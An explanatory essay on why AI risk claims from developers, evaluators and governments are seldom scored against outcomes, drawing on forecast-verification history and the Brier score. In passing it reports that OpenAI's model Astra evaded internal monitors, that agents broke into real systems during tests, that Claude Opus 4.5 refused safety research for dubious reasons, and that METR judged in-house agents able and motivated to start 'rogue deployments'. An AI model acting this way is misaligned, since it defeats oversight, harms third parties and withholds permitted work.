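# Why institutions resist tracking the accuracy of expert claims about AI safety

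## What it means to score a risk claim

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish *risk claims*, as do outside testers and some governments. A risk claim is a statement about how likely or severe a harm is, or about whether a system has a dangerous capability. For example, a company may write that its new model cannot help anyone design a novel biological weapon, or that the chance of a catastrophe is low. Developers decide whether to release models based on such claims.

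*Outcome scoring* is a way to find out whether the people who make risk claims tend to be right. Someone records the claims and later compares them with what happened, using a rule fixed in advance. Critics say that AI institutions seldom do this. Clinical psychologists, surgeons and intelligence analysts have faced the same complaint, and many of them fought against being scored.

### Who claims what

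By the end of 2025, twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published policies for handling severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for risk tiers that are "measurable". Outside evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute publish their own findings.

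Some of the resulting claims place a model on one side of a threshold. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results that comes with the model, gives the opposite verdict, "not crossed". Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones.

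Other claims grade a risk in words. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, as "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. A few months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of an older system card from "low" to "very low" to match a later passage. The correction was clerical, but it is hard to name an event that would have shown a reader which word was wrong. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's periodic published assessments of the dangers its models pose, use "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", without numbers.

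Some risk claims are about whether a safeguard works. OpenAI wrote that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. *Path to Astra* also contains a safeguard claim that can't be checked by waiting. Earlier in the year, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into another company's systems. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented this.

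The last kind of claim is a prediction that a capability will arrive by a certain date. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's leaders said they expected an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. A writer at The Information remarked on how specific the prediction was. OpenAI did revisit this prediction, declaring in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the goal, "according to our measurements".

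### From claim to score

Outcome scoring has five steps. Someone records the claim's exact wording and date. Someone writes a *resolution criterion*, the test that will decide whether the claim came true. Everyone waits for the outcome. A grader then applies the criterion to what happened and publishes the result, whichever way it went.

The research-intern forecast met most of these requirements. It named a month, and OpenAI publicly revisited the forecast within a week of that month. It also defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) made the obvious complaint that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI's own data also leave room for argument.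 Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", but a stricter grader might have wanted to know beforehand how much direction an intern may need.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s. In 1889, the meteorologist Clayton noted that people who judge a forecast's success usually allow it some latitude. He accepted the need for this but argued that they should state a definite amount, to keep out personal judgment and bias. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of that period, reports that Clayton also thought success figures were meaningful only if the events were clearly defined and the public knew the definitions.

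The criterion matters even more for a threshold claim. Such a claim is about the present, so graders wait for better tests. Three months after OpenAI called Astra Critical, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the model, with its cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. That seems to support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives a more mixed picture. On challenges built from real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. OpenAI's rating may well be right, but two honest graders could disagree about whether these results meet the definition's standard of "many hardened real-world critical systems", because it does not say how many systems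 count as many.

The main alternative is *process review*, which judges how someone produced and argued a claim without checking whether it proved right. For example, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. One of its headings covers how far that conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labor. A finding of this kind can show that an argument is weak, but not that its conclusion is false.

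Process review is also an old idea. In 1892 another meteorologist, Hazen, held that an expert should verify a forecast "from the map on which the prediction is based" and not from later maps. This method gives an answer now, and it is fair to a forecaster who reasoned well but was unlucky. But careful, well-documented arguments can be wrong time after time, and a reviewer who never looks at the later maps will not notice.

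### Why "percent correct" misleads

Once the outcomes are in, the natural thing is to count the share of claims that came out right. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps did this in 1884. From March through May he issued forecasts, mostly twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, each saying whether conditions favored tornadoes. A tornado forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared within the district during the period. Murphy pools the results:

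| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally hard. Because tornadoes are rare, nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were of "no tornado". An institution that declared every AI model safe could build up a similar record.

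A forecaster who always says "no tornado" also warns nobody. Finley caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes, but 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, summarizes his record as predicting tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. Whether his warnings were worth the false alarms depends on how much harm a missed tornado does compared with a needless alarm. Finley's employer, the Army, banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts while he was still developing his methods, partly for fear of mass panic, according to NOAA, the US weather agency.

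Gilbert and others proposed better measures within months. Gilbert's ignored the easy quiet periods and subtracted the hits that random guessing would produce, which gave Finley 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm, which gave 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a third formula and got 0.142. All three formulas are defensible, so someone choosing a formula after seeing the table could have made Finley look mediocre or poor. Outcome scoring therefore requires choosing both the formula and the criterion in advance.

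### Scoring probabilities

Part of Finley's difficulty was that he could only answer yes or no. He had no way to say "about one chance in four". Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau dealt with forecasts that do come as probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears his name. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

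$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $x_i$ is its outcome and $n$ is the number of events. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice the modern ones.)

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 5% chance, and one of them happens. For each of the nine that didn't happen, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.05, which squares to 0.0025, for a total of 0.0225. For the one that did, the gap is 0.95, which squares to 0.9025. The sum is 0.925, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.0925. A forecaster who said 10% every time scores 0.09, which is slightly better. One who said 50% every time, favoring neither outcome, scores 0.25. A forecaster who ruled out all ten events was right about nine of them but scores 0.10, worse than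 either of the first two.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Under earlier systems, he wrote, a forecaster might do better by studying the scoring rule than by studying the weather. His rule removes the temptation, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but states $q$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Brier commented that anyone who tried to beat the system with unjustified certainties was "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes a risk is 10% but reports a reassuring 0% should expect a worse score than if they had reported 10%.

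A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events given 10% should happen. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. In the example, the forecaster who said 10% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because all ten events got the same probability. A forecaster who gave 60% to the event that occurred and 5% to each of the others would have scored about 0.018.

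Forecasters can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but much worse at giving accurate probabilities. Brier reported a series of 85 rain forecasts in which rain fell on 7% of the occasions given a chance below 20%, and on half of those given 80% or more. These forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. That is easier to fix than an inability to tell the periods apart, because a forecaster who learns of it can adjust the numbers.

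Finley's forecasts were an extreme case of this. If each of his warnings counts as 100% and each all-clear as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, which is worse than the 0.018 for always saying "no tornado". Yet tornadoes came 28% of the time when he warned of them, and less than 1% of the time when he did not. Had he stated those two figures as his probabilities, he would have scored 0.0153. A tornado occurred in 1.8% of all periods, and a forecaster who gave that *base rate* every time would have scored 0.0179. Finley's score would have been 14% better, the same figure that Doolittle reached by a different method. This slightly overstates Finley's skill, because it uses frequencies that he could not have known until the season was over, but he did know something about tornadoes that "percent correct" had hidden.

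Even with the Brier score, the rarer the event, the easier it is to score well without skill, according to the online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international panel of meteorologists. Forecasters therefore compare their score with the score they would have got by always forecasting the base rate. Small batches of forecasts are also a problem, because chance can decide who scores better. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 5%, at least one will happen in about 40% of such batches. The forecaster who said 5% in the example lost narrowly to the one who said 10%, but may still have been the better judge. A single probability is even harder to check, so scoring requires batches of forecasts, and an AI developer adds to its batch one model at a time.

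## What happens to AI risk claims after they are published

Anyone scoring an AI developer's claims would have to recheck them for years, and would find few that include numbers. A December 2025 study of twelve developers' safety frameworks found that none publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, the accounts of how AI could lead to a particular harm. Developers do reassess the same dangers, sometimes every few months, but they are usually rating a newer model, and nobody has to decide whether the old rating was right.

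Most of the exceptions come from Anthropic. So do most of the failures described below, largely because Anthropic publishes so much about its own risk judgments. One of its claims is worth following from start to finish because both Anthropic and an outside reviewer revisited it within nine months.

### Anthropic's claim about automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first full risk report, which rated four dangers. One was that AI could automate research and development and greatly speed up technical progress, above all in AI. Anthropic feared that this could upset the balance of power between nations, or end in catastrophe if the AI systems had dangerous goals of their own. It called the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" but gave no number, and wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

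The rating depended on what Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, could not yet do. On one internal set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so those tests could no longer show much either. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought this more likely than not.

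Unlike most risk claims, the survey was in effect a forecast that could be checked at a set time, around May. But its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. If the model did not become a replacement researcher, their squared errors would be 0.0001 and 0.24, but the survey would record the same answer for both.

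METR reviewed the argument that spring with access to some of Anthropic's unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to the coarse answers, the small sample and a form that asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

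One of the five people never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published two versions of its review, one of the report as first issued and one that allowed for the correction. This was a small success for outside review, because a reader of the February report alone could not have known about the missing answer.

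The reviewers also thought that full automation of research was the wrong thing for Anthropic to look for. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not do this. METR replied that AI could enormously speed up progress well before that point, for instance by doing all the engineering and running and analyzing all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The claim therefore failed METR's process review but passed something close to an informal outcome check.

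The outcome check is good evidence about the model's abilities, since thousands of people would have had reason to notice and report a model that could do a scientist's job. It is much weaker evidence about whether the risk was "very low", because a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first few months would still most likely not cause one in that time.

#### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14. By then Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the new rule. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, provided that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its reviews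 of the August report.)

The new threshold is easier to score than the old one because it contains a number, and it covers the danger that METR had accused Anthropic of missing. But nobody can use the August verdict to grade the February one, because Anthropic was answering a different question in August. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable but worried about the habit of changing thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects a developer to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

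In August Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The technology news site SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR later read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

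The public sentence was consistent with the private one, because someone whose best guess is slightly under two can honestly write "not yet". Anthropic also admitted publicly that it was less confident than before, so readers knew the "no" was doubtful. But they could not tell from the public wording how close the private estimate was to the threshold.

#### Three verdicts in November

METR returned to the subject that autumn with far better access. According to Brinsa, between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, the report's cutoff date, was low. The review also called it "plausible that they had crossed their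 early warning threshold at the time".

This is the closest an outsider came to scoring a threshold claim. METR took a dated statement, looked at better evidence and published a view on whether the statement had been true when Anthropic made it. Its answer was "maybe", and the companion study shows why. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement, a composite of many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because the threshold was 2, these estimates cannot settle whether the statement was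 true.

The threshold's second condition, that AI be the plausible cause, was even less certain. METR put AI's share of the speed-up by October at roughly 80%, which it called a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that it fits reasonably well with a doubling of overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers would have to work perhaps ten times faster to double it. That calculation relies on simple assumptions about how the inputs combine, but it shows that the two figures need not conflict.

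Anthropic changed its own position in the same week. It had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought, based on the public documents, that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

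Anthropic said "not yet" in August and "yes" in November, but in November it did not say whether the August verdict had been right. Basing the new announcement on expectations left its August reading of the evidence unchanged. The wording of the threshold makes this possible. It is enough for Anthropic to *expect* the doubling, so to grade the August verdict an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's leaders believed that summer, as well as how fast the models were improving.

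No one checked an easier claim either. In February Anthropic had written, with low confidence, that its best estimate was "relatively steady" exponential progress over the last year or so. METR later dated the start of the faster pace to October 2025. At most the last few months of Anthropic's "year or so" fell in the faster period, and an analyst in February had little data on them, so the estimate may have been fair at the time. Still, the claim covers a specific period and a measurable quantity, and better measurements are now available, so the result of checking it would have been worth a paragraph in the August report.

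### Who could edit the reviews

METR depended on Anthropic for evidence, and in return Anthropic had some control over what METR published. The terms changed during the year:

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated R&D in the February report | Redact sensitive information; veto publication | Made no redactions |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release | Review and edit METR's summary | Reviewed the text; METR signed off on the final version |
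| October 2026 | Misalignment in the August report | Redact any part; veto publication | Made no redactions; its comments led to minor changes |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D in the August report, and the pace of Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace |

The veto in the spring arose because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement to see private material and the two organizations were still trying out the review process. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. METR (2026) produced a summary of its September tests under an unpaid agreement, and the summary first appeared in Anthropic's own system card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the reviewers were still working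 under the older terms in October. They had seen nothing beyond the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic's comments did not change any of their conclusions.

By November the stated terms no longer included the veto, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had cut anything that mattered to METR's findings. Anthropic had cut a great deal, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

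The reason for the redactions has some merit. If AI research is moving too fast, publishing how one laboratory sped up could make the problem worse. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the material was also commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse the reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

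The redactions matter more for outcome scoring than for an ordinary review because here they hide part of the outcome. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have argued that there was a single jump in the spring, when the Mythos models arrived, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. A careful outsider scoring the August claim from public data might therefore have marked "not yet" as correct and would have had no way to discover the problem.

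Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should next time.

### What else Anthropic revised

Coverage of the August report focused on a different danger. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". In August, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents and rated the risk of what it now called misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

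The risk may have grown between the February and August ratings, since the first was mainly about Opus 4.6 and the second covered newer and more capable models, including one that Anthropic used only internally. The change from "very low" to "low" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that February's rating was too low. As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, Anthropic's separate claims still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The new rating may be more honest, but it gives little evidence of whether the old one was accurate.

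#### The missing biological filters

The revision that came closest to a real score concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block those that might help someone build such a weapon. In February, Anthropic cited the classifiers as part of its case that the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible", and said it manually vetted users who were exempt from them.

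In August Anthropic disclosed that these filters had been off for the contractors who rate and test its models through human feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the protections, until April 2026, and it covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

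Anthropic then had one of its models read everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers.

Anthropic published the February report about nine months into this eleven-month gap, while the filters were still off, so its description of the safeguards was already wrong when it came out. Anthropic also changed the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade", although the new rating was no higher than "low".

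This case has most of what outcome scoring requires. Anthropic had made a dated claim, there was a fact that someone could check, and the company published the answer even though it was embarrassing. But there was no procedure for scoring the claim. Anthropic had not set out to test its February rating; it found a fault in its systems and then worked out what the fault meant for the rating. If no one had noticed the setting, the February claim would have stood. Since the review looked for dangerous conversations, a low count is reassuring about what the contractors did, but it can't show that "very low" was a fair description of a system with a gap that size.

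#### The break-ins

The cybersecurity incidents behind the misalignment rating also came to light only when Anthropic searched old records, in a large review it began after the events at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, and in September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

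The assessment diagnoses what went wrong in particular cases. It provides some evidence about earlier claims, but not enough to score them. In February, Anthropic had written that it would expect to learn of a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents even where it did not monitor its models directly, because affected users would report them. The break-ins do not refute that claim, since they happened during tests and not in ordinary use, but they make it less reassuring. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic whether it was sure it would notice such incidents.

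#### Looking back on purpose

Anthropic has deliberately compared some past tests with later experience. In the February report, it briefly considered whether testing before release had caught the problems that users met in its earlier models, and concluded that it generally had caught the non-catastrophic ones. Its tests had missed one behavior, which it gave as the closest thing to a counterexample it knew of. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in certain kinds of safety research.

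That passage deserves credit for addressing the right question and reporting a problem the tests missed. But it gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests caught nineteen problems out of twenty or six out of ten. It also covers only problems that came to Anthropic's attention, which would make any test look better than it is.

Anthropic also promised a regular section in future reports on "looking back". It would cover the company's decisions to keep developing and releasing more capable models, and changes to its safety plans, including goals it had failed to meet. Many companies avoid scoring themselves this way. But the list does not include earlier risk ratings, so the plan does not require Anthropic to check whether its "very low" rating was right.

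### Other developers, evaluators and governments

OpenAI has the clearest success among developers at following up on a published claim, because it returned to its research-intern forecast and published a result. But that forecast was about progress, so the company had a strong incentive to announce that it had come true. Developers have no such incentive to revisit a claim that a model is safe, because there is nothing to announce if the claim holds up.

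After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Like Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents, this kind of investigation explains an event. Someone would still have to compare the findings with OpenAI's earlier claims about its models and safeguards to judge how accurate those claims were.

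Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything like Anthropic's August revisions. Google and Meta did, however, give METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. METR was making a new risk claim about several companies and did not assess the accuracy of any developer's earlier claims.

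xAI is missing from that group, and from METR's list of companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz.

#### Evaluators on their own record

Evaluators also make risk claims, including when they endorse someone else's. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's ratings since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also warned in that review that Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehavior and that there might be more like it. The break-ins discovered that summer are at least consistent with the warning, although Anthropic's later reports also concerned newer models.

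METR does not appear to have published a record of how its endorsements and warnings have held up overall. Some of its expectations would be easy to include. Mowshowitz was surprised that the November findings surprised METR's own staff, who had not expected AI to be speeding up research so much. METR could score those expectations if the staff wrote them down beforehand. Its formal conclusions are harder to score because they contain phrases like "plausible" and "very low but not negligible", which pose the same problem in developers' reports.

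METR is better than most at keeping a record of what it first claimed. It kept both versions of its spring review on its site, explained in an appendix what it had changed and why, and recommended that readers use the original, so anyone who later wants to score METR can see what it first thought. In its advice to Anthropic, it also asked for survey answers that people could later compare with outcomes, such as "<1% chance" or any percentage the respondent chose.

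Government bodies have mostly published new assessments of AI rather than checking the accuracy of their earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute gives successive models the same or similar tests and reports when one first succeeds. These tests produce a useful history of what AI can do and can expose a developer's blind spots, as they did with the refusals in Opus 4.5, but they do not measure how good the institute's own judgments have been. The International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of experts surveys the evidence for governments, is likewise updated with each edition. Neither the institute nor the panel appears to have checked whether its past judgments were right, although individuals and research groups have done this for many forecasts about AI.

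It is hard to prove that a company doesn't track the accuracy of its claims, because it may keep a careful private record of which ones were right or wrong. Anthropic's private report shows that a developer's internal estimates can be more precise than its public ones. But a private record doesn't help outsiders decide how far to trust the company's next claim.

The published cases also give a skewed picture of who makes mistakes. Most of the errors described here are public because Anthropic disclosed them or gave METR access. Mowshowitz had expected faults at least as bad as those in the August report, but he had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all, and he thought slightly better of the company as a result. Constantin's headline was that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. Both reactions are reasonable, but a company's lawyers are likely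 to focus more on the second. A ranking of developers by known errors would put Anthropic near the bottom, below companies that have never published a rating specific enough to check.

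## What outsiders found when they scored AI forecasts

People outside the AI companies have scored forecasts about AI several times, usually using only public information. The biggest effort began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October, 169 people estimated the chances of catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and human extinction from AI, along with many smaller and nearer-term events. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate prediction.

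By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers with what had happened. Four of them concerned AI test results. The table gives the probability that each group had put on the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

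| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score on these questions is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. But the four errors are largely the same mistake, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved.

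Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated how much the price of clean hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so predicting "no change" had the same advantage as predicting "no tornado" in Finley's day. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it could beat the trend formula.

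The organizers had also hoped to learn whose warnings about extinction to trust. They found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, including AI. The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to decide whose longer forecasts deserve more weight, but says nobody yet knows how to apply such records to distant questions.

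In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. This approach seems more promising than hoping that people who predict test scores well will also predict catastrophe well.

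Forecasters in other contests have mostly shown the same bias. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress in a 2021 contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized, and again in his follow-up for 2023. One exception is a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones. Looking back six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall sense of the pace "just right".

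### Enthusiasts on 2025

Around the end of 2024, a website called AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 who answered were unusually bullish about AI and unusually worried about it. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. AI Digest later resolved the questions, and the research group Epoch AI analyzed the results:

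| Question about the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
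| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents did much better on AI than the tournament's participants had, although they were forecasting only one year ahead. Some of their accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement forecast around 30% too low and those who answered after it around 10% too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right. The organizers were partly to blame for one of the misses. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-year check, reports that they had told respondents the best Cybench score was 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

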